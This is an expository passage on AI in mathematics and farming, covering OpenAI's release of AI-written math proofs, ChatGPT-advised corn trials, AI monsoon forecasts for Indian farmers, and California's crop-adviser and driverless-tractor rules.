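The average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Human checking is much slower. If each of the 372 families has one main result and 42 percent of these results have Lean versions, about 215 do not. If two specialists each spent two weeks checking each of those, they would need more than 16 years of combined working time. The two weeks are a guess, and some proofs will be quick to read, but others will take months.

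Not just anyone can do this work. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant and that only one had a Lean proof. The list of summaries alone runs to about 40 pages.

Poorly written papers take longer to read. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. The colleague could not understand the paper and would have rejected it outright as a journal editor. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he read cited other people's work better.

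Opinions of the release vary just as widely. Michael Douglas of Harvard called it the start of a new era for mathematics. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, rejects the whole approach. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* quotes the association's call for mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

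Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have been sensible, because readers could have started with the proofs least likely to contain a false step and concentrated on whether the theorems were stated correctly and mattered. Instead, they had to work out for themselves which manuscripts deserved their time.

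International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI also chose what to publish, releasing the results it judged significant from the roughly 4,000 problems its model was given. The company gave statistics on the attempts, but Sutherland wants it to publish the unsolved problems too. These would show other mathematicians where the model fails, much as the 38 failed drugs would put the two successes in context.

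It is less clear who chose the 4,000 problems. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of them, because they are very specialised or go against what experts believed. They suspect that the model generated these problems, and OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this. If they are right, people at OpenAI mainly decided what to publish, and had less say over the goal than the researchers at Polybot or A-Lab, who decided what to look for.

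### Credit and the right to publish

Checking a proof in Lean also does not show who deserves credit for its ideas. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. The proof could be correct whichever side is right, so settling the dispute would take evidence of what the company and its model had access to, and outsiders do not have that evidence.

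Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* covers similar accusations made earlier, over the ten results from August. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, more than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement complaining that OpenAI had left no time to write the work up properly or cite earlier research. An author who does not know where an argument came from cannot credit it properly, so failing to understand a proof can be unfair to other researchers even when the proof is sound.

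OpenAI asked some mathematicians to form an advisory board, but they set up AGMAI as an independent group instead. AGMAI states that it has no power to make decisions at any company and that each company is responsible for its own decisions. OpenAI said it had used the group's recommendations for the October release. It did not follow the group's first request, that AI companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers cannot use.

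Three weeks after the release, OpenAI tried another arrangement. On October 26 it announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe the universe, exists in a mathematically rigorous form. Five physicists have the 1,147-page proof and will decide what to do with it; according to Hindustan Times, they want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Their review could stop a wrong proof from reaching other researchers. But OpenAI announced the result before the review was finished, so other mathematicians have to evaluate the claim without reading the proof.

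## Farmers acting on AI plans and forecasts in Nebraska and India

Farmers usually have to act on advice before anyone knows whether it is right, and they bear most of the loss if it is wrong. OpenAI withdrew three faulty manuscripts a day after releasing them, but a farmer cannot undo sowing too early. How much farmers decide for themselves depends partly on whether the advice is a plan or a forecast. A plan specifies an action, such as putting 25 mm of water on the corn on Thursday. A forecast gives only the likely weather, such as rains starting in the second week of June, and the farmer decides what to do about it. Researchers in Nebraska followed an AI's plan through most of a corn season, while India's government has sent AI forecasts to tens of millions of farmers.

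### A corn season on ChatGPT's advice

In 2024, Nipuna Chamara and colleagues at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln entered the Testing Ag Performance Solutions (TAPS) farming competition with ChatGPT-4o, an LLM from OpenAI, as their adviser. That year's irrigated corn contest at North Platte had 38 teams, including several that the university ran for comparison, according to TAPS's *Farm Management Competitions Report*. Each team managed three plots in different parts of one field, less than half an acre in all, and the organisers scaled up its costs and harvest to a farm of 3,000 acres. University staff did the physical work, so the teams only had to make the management decisions.

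They had eight decisions to make: when to kill the winter cover crop, which corn to plant and how densely, how much nitrogen and water to apply, whether to spray insecticide, which insurance to buy, and when and how to sell the grain. ChatGPT chose the seed, the date for killing the cover crop, and the water, fertiliser and pesticide. People kept control of the grain sales, and the researchers don't list insurance among the AI's decisions.

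The researchers gave ChatGPT records of decisions from earlier competitions, laboratory soil results, the organisers' emails asking for each decision, and the latest sensor readings of weather and soil moisture. In the irrigation season, the pivot ran every Monday and Thursday. A team had to submit its order by 10 a.m., or its plots got no water that day. ChatGPT was in advisory mode because the researchers could change its recommendation before submitting it.

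The competition's rules also barred teams from applying more than an inch (25 mm) of water at a time, or more than 30 pounds of nitrogen per acre in any one dose through the pivot. These limits would have blocked a prescription like the six metres of water that Agri-SCHOLAR's optimiser produced when it ran without bounds.

ChatGPT's plots ranked eighth out of 31 in yield and 13th in agronomic efficiency, the extra grain per pound of nitrogen compared with a control farm that got no irrigation and almost no fertiliser. *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (2026), a University of Nebraska–Lincoln summary by Cory Walters, one of the researchers, adds that the yield was significantly higher than the average farmer's. But water-use efficiency was below average, and other teams made more money.

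TAPS does not identify the AI's farm in its tables, but Farm 20 fits the published ranks best. It is eighth in yield counting the university's benchmark farm and seventh without it, and accounts of the trial give both ranks for the AI. The match is an inference, because TAPS left five research farms out of the tables and the AI's may be one of them.

| Farm | Yield (bushels per acre) | Water applied (inches) | Extra bushels per inch of water | Price per bushel | Profit per acre |
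|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm 20, probably the AI's | 277.8 | 11.20 | 6.31 | $4.03 | $10 |
| Farm 19 | 276.1 | 6.59 | 10.46 | $4.09 | $89 |
| Farm 6, the most profitable | 294.1 | 8.96 | 9.70 | $4.28 | $178 |
| Average | 262.0 | 7.91 | 7.75 | $4.14 | about $14 |

The average profit is a calculation from the results of the 31 competing teams, about half of which lost money.

Farm 19 harvested almost as much as Farm 20 with little more than half the water and two-thirds of the nitrogen. Farm 20 also paid for an insecticide, and TAPS's entomologists later found that spraying had brought no economic benefit that year because there were few pests. If Farm 20 was the AI's farm, the AI's plan produced a lot of corn but at too high a cost.

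Missing data may explain part of the waste. Walters writes that ChatGPT struggled when it lacked weather forecasts, irrigation costs or information about differences within the field. Without the price of water, an adviser can hardly judge whether another inch is worth the cost, and without a forecast, it cannot hold off on irrigating because rain is coming.

The researchers decided Farm 20's grain sales, which also cost the farm money. It would have earned about $31 more per acre at the average price, and about $86 more per acre at $4.34, the best price any team got without an insurance payment. Comparing the teams' profits therefore tests the researchers' selling as well as the AI's farming.

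### What one season can show

Walters reports that the researchers occasionally adjusted the AI's recommendations based on their own knowledge of the situation or because conditions had changed. He does not say in his summary how often they did so or what they changed, so the result is hard to interpret. The researchers might have saved water by cutting an inch to half an inch before a storm, or wasted nitrogen by adding some that the corn did not need, and in either case the credit or blame would be theirs rather than the AI's. As with Polybot, to measure the effect of the researchers' changes, the team would have needed a second run without them.

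The three plots evened out differences in the soil, but they shared one summer's weather and one series of answers from ChatGPT. An LLM can answer the same question differently when asked again, so a second farm advised by ChatGPT might have ranked differently. The control farm yielded 207 bushels per acre, about three-quarters of Farm 20's yield, so a poor plan could do only limited harm on that soil in a season without hail or wind damage.

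The trial shows that a general-purpose chatbot could produce workable orders for a whole season, at least with specialists checking them, but not that ChatGPT farms better than an average grower.

GPT-4o was already an old model when the paper appeared in 2026. Chamara competed again in 2025 with newer AI tools that could look up weather and market news themselves. *AI Supports Smarter Crop Management* (2026), a Farms.com article, reports that his team won the prize for the highest yield in the irrigated corn contest at Mead, a different site. This time the AI also advised on sales, suggesting that the team lock in corn prices early because new tariffs had unsettled the market. The article says this improved the team's profit.

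Better models may well have helped, but the field, the weather, the data and the rivals had also changed. Chamara also had support from experts in agronomy and agricultural economics. He is not a farmer, and he expects an experienced farmer could do more with the same tools.

### From a plan to a forecast

Like Agri-SCHOLAR's advisories, a plan combines a prediction with a judgement about what is worth having. A forecast leaves this judgement to the farmer.

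In an invented example, two Indian farmers each have a hectare to sow. Sowing today will earn 20,000 rupees if the rains hold and lose 10,000 in seed and labour if they fail. Waiting two weeks will earn 8,000 either way. A forecast gives a 70 percent chance that the rains will hold, so sowing today earns an average of 0.7 × 20,000 − 0.3 × 10,000 = 11,000 rupees, 3,000 more than waiting. The first farmer has savings and sows today, but the second waits because losing 10,000 rupees would force her to borrow at a ruinous interest rate.

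Both farmers have chosen sensibly. A plan designed for the highest average profit would have had both sow, and the second farmer might have followed it without learning that sowing had a 30 percent chance of ruining her.

The forecaster still makes some choices for the farmer, such as what counts as the start of the monsoon. A farmer who sows after the first good shower can lose the seedlings in a dry spell that follows. In its newest local forecasts, India's weather service therefore defines the start mainly by five days of continuous rain with no prolonged dry spell in the next 30 days. This definition suits sowing much better than other decisions, such as when to repair a roof.

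### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent monsoon forecasts by text message to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, up to four weeks before the rain. In a statement carried in Sakshi Post's *AI-based weather forecasting*, the ministry describes the programme as the first of its kind. Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* (2025) lists the decisions left to farmers: when to plant, whether to buy more seed, whether to switch crops, and whether to wait.

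The University of Chicago tested several AI weather models, which learn from past records how the atmosphere tends to develop. It produced the forecasts by combining two of them, Google's NeuralGCM and a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with historical data.

This testing was necessary because developers do not normally build AI weather models for Indian farmers. According to *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026), developers usually train the models to reduce errors across the whole globe over periods of less than a day. Most of the models also learn from rainfall data with known shortcomings. The benchmark instead measured how well each model predicted the start of the monsoon, and some showed useful skill.

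The 2025 monsoon was a hard test of the forecasts because it arrived early, then stopped moving north for 20 days. The ministry says the forecasts correctly identified the pause. The messages went out weekly, so a farmer who had prepared to sow could learn of the delay and wait.

It is less certain whether many farmers did so. Precision Development, which advises farmers by phone, took part in the programme with the ministry, Google and the University of Chicago. Its *Pioneering AI powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* quotes a farmer who found the forecast accurate and intends to rely on such information in future. Its *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* reports that 90 percent of farmers surveyed by phone about an earlier round of forecasts called the information useful for planting decisions. Farmers may say this out of politeness,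 or because they liked receiving the messages, even if they planted nothing differently. An accurate forecast also doesn't help a farmer who cannot act on it.

The India Meteorological Department launched its own AI system in May 2026. According to Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India* (2026), the system issues forecasts every Wednesday for 3,196 blocks, which are subdivisions of a district. The forecasts extend up to four weeks ahead, with a stated error of four days. Mint's *IMD to forecast monsoon arrival at block level* reports that the department planned to distribute them through apps, text messages and local farm advisers. Only about 55 percent of India's sown land is irrigated, and farmers on the rest depend on rain.

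That year's monsoon showed why local forecasts matter. On May 15, the service predicted that the rains would reach the southern state of Kerala on May 26, but they came late, as Sangomla (2026) reports in *Monsoon 2026 has arrived*. In *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*, Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026) describe how the delay and erratic rain in June left smallholders less time to sow, and they criticise local advice as weak. The missed date shows the risk to farmers of treating a forecast as certain, but it came from a separate national forecast and is not evidence against the AI system.

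### The Telangana trial

To find out what a forecast changes, researchers have to compare farmers who receive it with similar farmers who do not. Burlig, Jina and colleagues made this comparison in Telangana, a state in southern India, for *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*. The average farm there covers one hectare, and according to NBER's *Weather Forecasts and Farming Practices in India*, the monsoon brings 80 percent of the year's rain.

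The researchers randomly divided 250 villages into three groups. Farmers in the first group received a forecast of the monsoon's arrival well in advance. Farmers in the second got index insurance, which pays out based on a measurement such as rainfall rather than an inspection of the fields. The third group got neither. The forecast group had 497 households in 100 villages, according to J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes.

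The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany issued the forecast about 40 days before the rains. Its model calculates the probability of each possible start date, and the farmers received a range of likely dates. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* reports that the forecast had been right in each of the previous ten years, but was right in only about 73 percent of years when researchers tested it on the past half-century. The longer test suggests that farmers should expect the forecast to be wrong about one year in four.

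The Potsdam forecast apparently did not use AI. Precision Development helped send it to 850,000 farmers in Telangana before 2025, yet calls the 2025 programme India's first AI-based one. The trial is therefore evidence about how farmers respond to an early forecast, not about how accurate AI is. Its results should apply to AI forecasts that are about as reliable and that farmers trust as much. The timing differs, though, and a forecast that arrives four weeks ahead may come too late for a farmer who has to rent land or arrange a loan.

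Burlig and colleagues expected farmers to respond differently to the same forecast, depending on when they had thought the rains would start. A forecast that the rains will start between June 10 and June 18 is good news for a farmer who expected them on June 25, because her growing season will be longer than she thought, but bad news for a neighbour who expected them on June 3. If the first farmer plants more and the neighbour plants less, the village average may hardly change even though both have used the forecast. The researchers therefore compared each farmer's response with what he or she had expected beforehand.

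The Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025) reports that farmers who received good news cultivated more land, added new crops and spent 34 percent more before the harvest. Some of them also made higher profits. An earlier version of *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation* reports that farmers who received bad news cut back substantially on land and certain inputs.

Farm income alone could understate how much a farmer gains from a forecast of a poor season. If she plants less because of the forecast, she will not have a large harvest, but she avoids spending money on seed and fertiliser that would have been wasted, and she may have time to find other work.

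Insurance, by contrast, encouraged optimistic farmers to invest more but did not help them make better choices, according to a University of Chicago account of the study. This makes sense because insurance reduces a farmer's losses in a bad season but does not help predict one.

### Chatbots for smallholders

Unlike a text message, a chatbot can answer a farmer's own question, such as one about yellow spots on her maize. It can also turn a forecast back into a plan. If she asks whether to sow this week and it answers yes, that answer includes a decision about how much risk she should take, possibly made without the information that she has no savings.

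*Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (2025) presents Krishi Sathi, a chatbot that asks Indian farmers for missing details over several turns before it gives advice. It bases that advice on relevant material from an agricultural database. Farmers can type or speak to it in Hindi or English, and the speech option helps those who read little. How well the chatbot protects a poor farmer depends on whether it also asks about her finances.

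*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five services used in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. A farmer asks a question by phone, WhatsApp or app. Software turns the speech into text and translates it, and an LLM drafts an answer using farming documents and data on weather, soil and markets. The software then translates the answer back and reads it aloud. A mistake at any stage can spoil the advice. For example, if the software transcribes the name of a pest incorrectly, the LLM may give good advice about a different pest.

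In a study of 800 farmers, the services had a net promoter score of about 60, meaning that the percentage of users who would warmly recommend them was about 60 points higher than the percentage who were unenthusiastic or worse. That is a high score, but it measures satisfaction, and a farmer can be pleased with a quick, polite answer in her own language and still lose her crop by following it. Collis and colleagues also publish sets of questions with approved answers for testing whether an LLM's advice is correct. To learn whether the advice raises incomes, researchers would need a trial like the one in Telangana.

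Outsiders cannot always check these services. *AgroAskAI* (2025), which presents a competing system, reports that Farmer.Chat, a chatbot for smallholders, restricted independent evaluation by requiring users to upload their own material or join a registered team. AgroAskAI uses a second AI program to review its answers, which may catch some errors, but the farmer is still the first person to judge the advice.

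### Deciding without a reserve

The Nebraska teams risked no money of their own, and TAPS required each team to insure its crop. They could draw on soil sensors, seed dealers' recommendations and university staff. Even so, many American growers prefer a human expert's advice to a program's, but a smallholder in Bihar may have no human expert to ask.

A farmer has the right to ignore a chatbot's advice, but she asked for it because she did not know the answer, and her own guess may be worse. She mainly lacks a second opinion and the means to survive a mistake.

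Advice can allow for this by including a smaller step. The farmer in the earlier example could sow half her hectare now and half in two weeks. If the rains held, she would earn 14,000 rupees, and if they failed, she would lose 1,000. Her average earnings would fall from 11,000 to 9,500 rupees, but she would no longer risk a loss that forced her to borrow. A chatbot could suggest this only if it gave her the odds and asked what she could afford to lose.

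Sending the same advice to millions of people adds another danger. When one farmer misjudges the rains, her relatives and neighbours may be able to lend her seed or money. If a whole district sows early because of the same wrong forecast, the farmers all lose their seed at the same time and have nothing to lend each other. Insurance that covers the whole district could help. However, the Telangana trial gave no village both the forecast and the insurance, so it cannot show whether poorer farmers would make more use of a forecast if they were also insured.

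## Crop advisers, licences and driverless tractors

A smallholder in Bihar may have nobody to check a chatbot's advice with, but a California grower can call a pest control adviser. The adviser needs a state licence to recommend a pesticide and must put the recommendation in writing. California also requires an operator at the controls of moving farm machinery, which keeps driverless tractors out of fields where people are working. The state wrote both rules before today's AI, on the assumption that a person would give the advice or drive the machine.

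### One spray, five parties

In this invented example, a California wine-grape grower is worried about powdery mildew, a fungus that spoils grapes. A software company's program analyses weather data and leaf photographs, then proposes a fungicide, a dose and a date. An adviser who works for the local farm-supply retailer reviews the proposal, changes it if necessary and signs it. The grower accepts it, and a hired applicator sprays the vines.

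The program might schedule the spraying too late to stop mildew from ruining the crop. The spray might also drift onto an organic vineyard next door, whose owner could then no longer sell the grapes as organic.

California's Food and Agricultural Code defines a recommendation as instruction or advice about a particular application on a particular piece of property. People who give such advice to growers generally need an adviser's licence from the state's Department of Pesticide Regulation, which examines them on the law and on the kinds of pest they will handle. The adviser signs and dates a written recommendation that names the pest, the pesticide, the dose, the place and the timing or conditions for spraying. It must also warn of any damage the adviser should reasonably expect.

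An adviser who signs a recommendation vouches for it even if a program wrote every line. In CropLife's *AI As a Human Tool, Not Standalone Option in Agriculture*, Daren Coppock, who heads the Agricultural Retailers Association, says that if he used AI for a recommendation and it went wrong, "I'm still liable because my name is on that recommendation". He is describing how the industry sees its position, and a court would also look at the facts, such as whether the adviser had inspected the vines. An adviser who visits the vineyard and finds mildew already spreading can bring the recommended date forward. If she signs 60 proposals in an afternoon, she still has the authority to change them but no time to inspect each vineyard.

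Growers decide whether to spray. California law does not generally require them to consult an adviser about their own land, but they need a county permit for the pesticides the state restricts most tightly.

The applicator makes the last decision. He has to follow the pesticide's label and check his equipment, the weather and the surrounding property before and during the work. He must not start or continue if there is a reasonable possibility of damage to a neighbour's crop. If the wind picks up and creates that risk, he has to stop, even if the adviser has signed the recommendation and the grower wants the job finished.

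### Who pays when it goes wrong

The table shows each party's usual starting position under ordinary negligence and contract law. The details of a case or contract can change the result.

| Party | Decision | If mildew ruins the crop | If the spray drifts next door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software supplier | How the program turns data into a proposal | May owe little if the contract limits its liability | May owe a share if a fault in the program contributed |
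| Adviser | Whether to sign, change or reject the proposal | Answers for careless advice | Answers for ignoring an obvious danger |
| Retailer | Which software its advisers use | Usually pays for its adviser's carelessness | Usually pays for its adviser's carelessness |
| Grower | Whether to spray | Bears the loss unless he can show that someone else is liable | May be liable along with the applicator |
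| Applicator | Whether conditions are safe, and how to spray | Liable if he used the wrong dose or missed rows | Usually the first person the neighbour blames |

Software contracts commonly disclaim any promise of accurate results and cap what the supplier owes. Suppose the grower pays $2,000 a year for the program, the contract caps claims at one year's fees, and the lost crop was worth $90,000. Even if the supplier admits the mistake, the grower is $88,000 short. He can try to recover the rest from the retailer if its adviser should have noticed the problem. But if a careful adviser would also have trusted the date, he bears that loss himself. The neighbour never agreed to the cap, so it does not limit a claim for the organic grapes.

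Duan and Fleming-Muñoz (2026), in *AI isn't likely to wipe out all farming jobs*, make the same point about Australia. When AI-supported decisions fail, farmers and advisers face the financial losses, regulatory scrutiny and damage to their reputations. The researchers found that farmers judged new technology by how it affected their business risk and accountability, as well as by how well it worked.

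A supplier can also take on some of the risk. *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers' Intention to Use Decision Support Tools* (Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) mentions a product from the chemical company BASF that combines AI advice on wheat fungicides with compensation if a farmer follows the advice and it fails. This protects the farmer's income but makes it more expensive to disagree with the advice. A farmer who sees disease that the program missed might lose the cover by spraying earlier than recommended. To avoid this, the contract could allow changes that an adviser approves in writing.

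### Advice without an adviser

The licence protects a grower only if a licensed person is involved. If the grower sends a photo of a leaf to a general chatbot and sprays whatever product it names, nobody has signed the recommendation.

A program cannot hold a licence, but the company that sells it might need one, or might need to employ someone who has one. The code defines a recommendation as advice about a particular application on a particular property. A message telling a grower to spray block 4 with a certain product on Friday seems to fit that definition, while an article about mildew does not. A chatbot can move from general information to specific advice as soon as the user describes the field. Applying the definition then means deciding whether the company made the recommendation or the grower worked it out with the company's tool.

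California's regulators have also had to deal with spraying machines. California Farm Bureau's *Agricultural Technology* (2026) describes a recent state law that lets the Department of Pesticide Regulation update its rules for licensed people who spray from drones. The agenda for the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Autonomous Agricultural Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) lists a briefing by the department on autonomous spraying equipment. Licensing rules can establish who may operate a spraying machine, but they leave open who is responsible for a program that chose the pesticide.

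### The Bonn experiment

Massfeller and colleagues at the University of Bonn tested whether growers would want AI advice without an adviser. In autumn 2024, they surveyed a representative sample of 250 German arable farmers online, following a plan they had registered in advance.

Each farmer compared a human adviser with an AI tool three times, with both recommending fungicide for wheat. The researchers gave a success rate for each, meaning how often its past advice had improved a farm's economic result over the farmer's usual practice. The human's rate was 85, 90 and 95 percent, once each in random order, and the AI's rate was drawn at random from the same three numbers. The researchers told the farmers that everything else was equal, including the data needed and the time to get an answer. The farmers then said how much more they would pay for one than for the other. A farmer who cared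 only about the success rate would pay the same for both whenever the rates were equal.

In *Are Farmers Algorithm-Averse?* (2025), a later paper on the experiment, Massfeller and colleagues estimate that for most farmers, the AI had to outperform the human adviser by 11 to 30 percent to be worth as much. If the two performed equally well, the AI had to cost 21 to 56 percent less.

The upper end of the performance range is harder to interpret than the price range. In the design that the conference paper describes, the AI's largest possible lead over an adviser was a success rate of 95 percent against 85, or about 12 percent. To do 30 percent better than that adviser, an AI would have to succeed in more than 110 percent of cases. The estimate therefore goes beyond anything the farmers saw, and suggests that some of them would not value an AI as highly as a good adviser even if it were never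 wrong.

The survey also measured anxiety about AI with 16 statements that farmers rated from 1 to 7. More anxious farmers offered less for the AI at the same level of performance. The preliminary estimate of this effect was −0.35 on the model's scale, with a 90 percent probability that the effect is between −0.40 and −0.31. In a separate part of the survey, on whether farmers intended to use such a tool, the estimated effect of anxiety was −0.56, but its size is very uncertain, with a range from −1.03 to 0.00.

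This is stronger evidence of algorithm aversion than a count of refusals, because the farmers knew how often each source had been right. It does not show that they were irrational. Two advisers can each be wrong one time in ten, but one adviser's mistakes may waste a spray while the other's lose the crop. Farmers may also have assumed that a human adviser would come to look at the damage and that the adviser's employer might pay for it. Most of the farmers sampled had had good or excellent experiences with their advisers over the previous five years, and rather bad ones with older software. Repeating the experiment with the same compensation for bad advice from either source would show how much of the price difference is due to liability.

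The choices were also hypothetical, as Massfeller and colleagues acknowledge. A farmer who moves a slider in a survey might decide differently when spending real money.

Refusing good advice can do harm beyond the farm. Massfeller and colleagues cite research in which decision tools halved fungicide use compared with spraying on a fixed schedule, without increasing disease. Maßfeller's dissertation, *Farmers' Behavior and Policy Design in the Era of Smart Farming Technology* (2026), suggests that farmers could overcome some of their aversion by learning from each other. Her separate study of 313 sugar beet growers found that they were most likely to adopt new technology if they saw it used in many nearby fields and talked to many people who used it.

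Evidence from the United States is thinner. Valley News Today's *Survey shows farmers split on AI use in the fields* reports a survey of 166 producers by MorganMyers, an agricultural marketing firm, and the market researcher Ag Access. Nearly half used AI tools such as ChatGPT at least weekly, but only 24 percent fully or somewhat trusted their recommendations for the farm. Thirty percent said that being able to override the AI would increase their trust, while about twice as many wanted results from real farms. The survey is weak evidence about American farmers in general, because even with a random sample of this size the percentages could be off by seven or eight points, and people who answer a marketing firm's survey about AI may not be typical.

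### What crop advisers want from software

In a much larger study, Maaz Gardezi of Virginia Tech and colleagues questioned more than 2,000 certified crop advisers in North America, according to the University of Vermont, where several of the researchers work. Their certification is a professional qualification separate from California's licence.

The researchers used a discrete-choice experiment, in which people choose between products that differ in several features. The tools in this study differed in cost, accuracy, spatial precision, the data they required and who owned those data. If an adviser repeatedly picks a less accurate tool that needs less data, her choices show how much accuracy she would give up for convenience.

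Advisers preferred tools that used satellite data and needed little manual input over extremely accurate tools that required extensive measurements on the farm. They ranked tools much higher if users kept full or shared control of the data than if a company owned the data exclusively. Advisers who worried about privacy remained sceptical, while those who were optimistic about AI were more willing to supply a lot of data.

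The advisers also wanted to calibrate a tool to local conditions, check its results in the field and edit its recommendations. The university does not list editing among the features in the experiment, so advisers may not have had to choose between it and accuracy or money. But wanting to edit makes sense for anyone who has to sign the result. If the software allowed only acceptance or refusal, an adviser who disagreed with the dose would have to discard the whole plan or sign one she thought was wrong.

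Control of the data also matters for liability. If mildew destroys the crop in the earlier example, the adviser needs to show what the program proposed, what she changed and what the weather readings were at the time. A company that holds the only copy would control the evidence in a dispute about its own product. It would be easier to establish who made the mistake if the tool saved the original and edited recommendations for both the adviser and the grower.

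### California's operator rule

Once the grower has accepted the advice, a machine may carry it out. In Hopland, north of San Francisco, six robots treat 200 acres of organic vineyard after dark with ultraviolet light, which damages the DNA of powdery mildew. Each weighs about 900 pounds, roughly a tenth as much as a tractor with a spray rig. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that a person in the field controls the robots and nobody rides on them.

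California's workplace safety code requires all self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". The rule dates from 1977, according to Hampton, a writer for the California Farm Bureau. It was meant to prevent tractor rollovers and to stop drivers from jumping off moving machines.

The code allows an operator to control a machine away from the driving seat only if the operator can see its path and anyone nearby, stays within 10 feet of the controls and is close enough to stop it. The machine may not go faster than 2 miles per hour. In five seconds, it would cover about 15 feet at that speed, while a tractor at 5 miles per hour would cover about 37 feet. A supervisor watching several tractors on a screen might therefore notice a worker in the way and still stop the machine too late.

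The state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, enforces the code. In a 2024 memo, it accepted driverless machines where no workers are in the zone of danger, which mostly means empty fields. Angela Godwin, Mendocino County's agricultural commissioner, thinks night work like the robots' meets this condition, but Cal/OSHA has not confirmed it. If the person who controls the robots is an employee, the field may not count as empty.

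### Two petitions and a missing safety record

A separate body, the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, writes the rules. Manufacturers first petitioned it in November 2018. Berg explains in *Evaluation of Petition No. 571 to amend title 8 section 3441* that they wanted permission to use autonomous equipment without an operator on board or at the controls. The board refused in 2019, after Cal/OSHA found a lack of research on safety.

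Monarch Tractor, which made electric tractors that could drive themselves, filed the second petition in December 2021. Cal/OSHA recommended refusal and argued that the rule covers self-driving tractors although it does not mention them, according to the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board. Precision Farming Dealer's *Monarch Tractor's Petition for Updated Autonomous Tractor Regulations Denied* reports that the petition failed by three votes to four in June 2022. The board told its staff to follow Monarch's trial under an experimental variance, a temporary exemption for testing. Several members objected that the trial had left out farmworker unions. David Thomas, then the chair, insisted that workers' representatives had to take part at some point, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*.

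In November 2025 Monarch, the company whose trial the board had chosen to watch, filed notices that it was laying off 97 workers, so it could no longer supply much evidence. An advisory committee of growers, manufacturers, unions, academics and regulators had met three times by then. It found almost no data on injuries involving autonomous tractors anywhere, mainly because accident reports do not distinguish them from ordinary tractors, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*.

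The unions wanted data from California farms, but Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the committee, says growers cannot legally collect it. This is true of tractors working unattended among people, which worry the unions most. But a tractor is already allowed to steer itself if an operator sits at the controls, and the operator could record every intervention. Companies can also apply for a variance, although the process is slow and only Monarch had completed it by late 2025.

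California treats trucks differently from tractors. In April 2026 the Department of Motor Vehicles lifted its ban on heavy driverless trucks on public roads. Companies must test with a safety driver and cover 500,000 miles at each stage of certification, to build a safety record before they remove the driver. The Teamsters union says the change endangers jobs and road safety, and has sued, arguing that the department did not properly study the economic effects (*California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters' lawsuit says*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The union also had a seat on the tractor committee.

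### Safety and jobs

Both sides cite safety. Farm groups point out that a driverless tractor has no driver to crush if it rolls over, and that autonomous spraying keeps workers away from pesticides. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau calls it absurd that similar machines may run without a rider in parks and along roadsides but not on farms. Growers also say they cannot find enough workers.

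Agri-Pulse's *Driverless tractors stoke fear mongering at Cal/OSHA* lists fears raised before the board that a tractor might lose its connection and crush a worker, a sensor might break, or hackers might take control. Despite the dismissive headline, a failed sensor is an ordinary fault that any design has to handle. Removing the driver protects the driver, but the danger to people on foot depends on whether the machine detects them. A driverless tractor could therefore reduce total injuries and still put pickers at greater risk.

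Keeping an operator on board does not remove that danger either. An operator who rides a self-steering tractor all day has to watch for a rare failure, which Bainbridge thought people do badly, and will be the nearest person to blame if the tractor hits somebody. If the victim is a farmworker, the employer's workers' compensation insurance will normally pay regardless of fault, and the worker may also be able to sue the manufacturer over a defect.

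John Shutske, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and other safety experts recommend combining several protections. Machines would meet design standards, record near misses and stay within electronic boundaries, and workers would be notified when one was operating. Models that work near people would also have to pass a final performance test.

The board's staff set out four options in late 2025:

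- allow only light, slow, low-powered machines in fields with people
- require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing
- require Cal/OSHA's approval before any autonomous machine goes on sale, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses
- make no new rule and continue to grant variances case by case.

The first option would suit the Hopland robots but not a full-size tractor. The second is closest to the truck rules and would produce some of the missing data. Miiller warns that approving every machine would overwhelm Cal/OSHA, and Connie Bowen, who invests in farm technology, says that young companies would run out of money while they waited. Several advocates pushed for the fourth option. Karen Carte of Agtonomy, which makes driverless tractor systems, told the board that the other three would not work efficiently. But the fourth leaves the operator rule in force, and Bowen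 warned that relying heavily on variances would tie up Cal/OSHA's limited staff.

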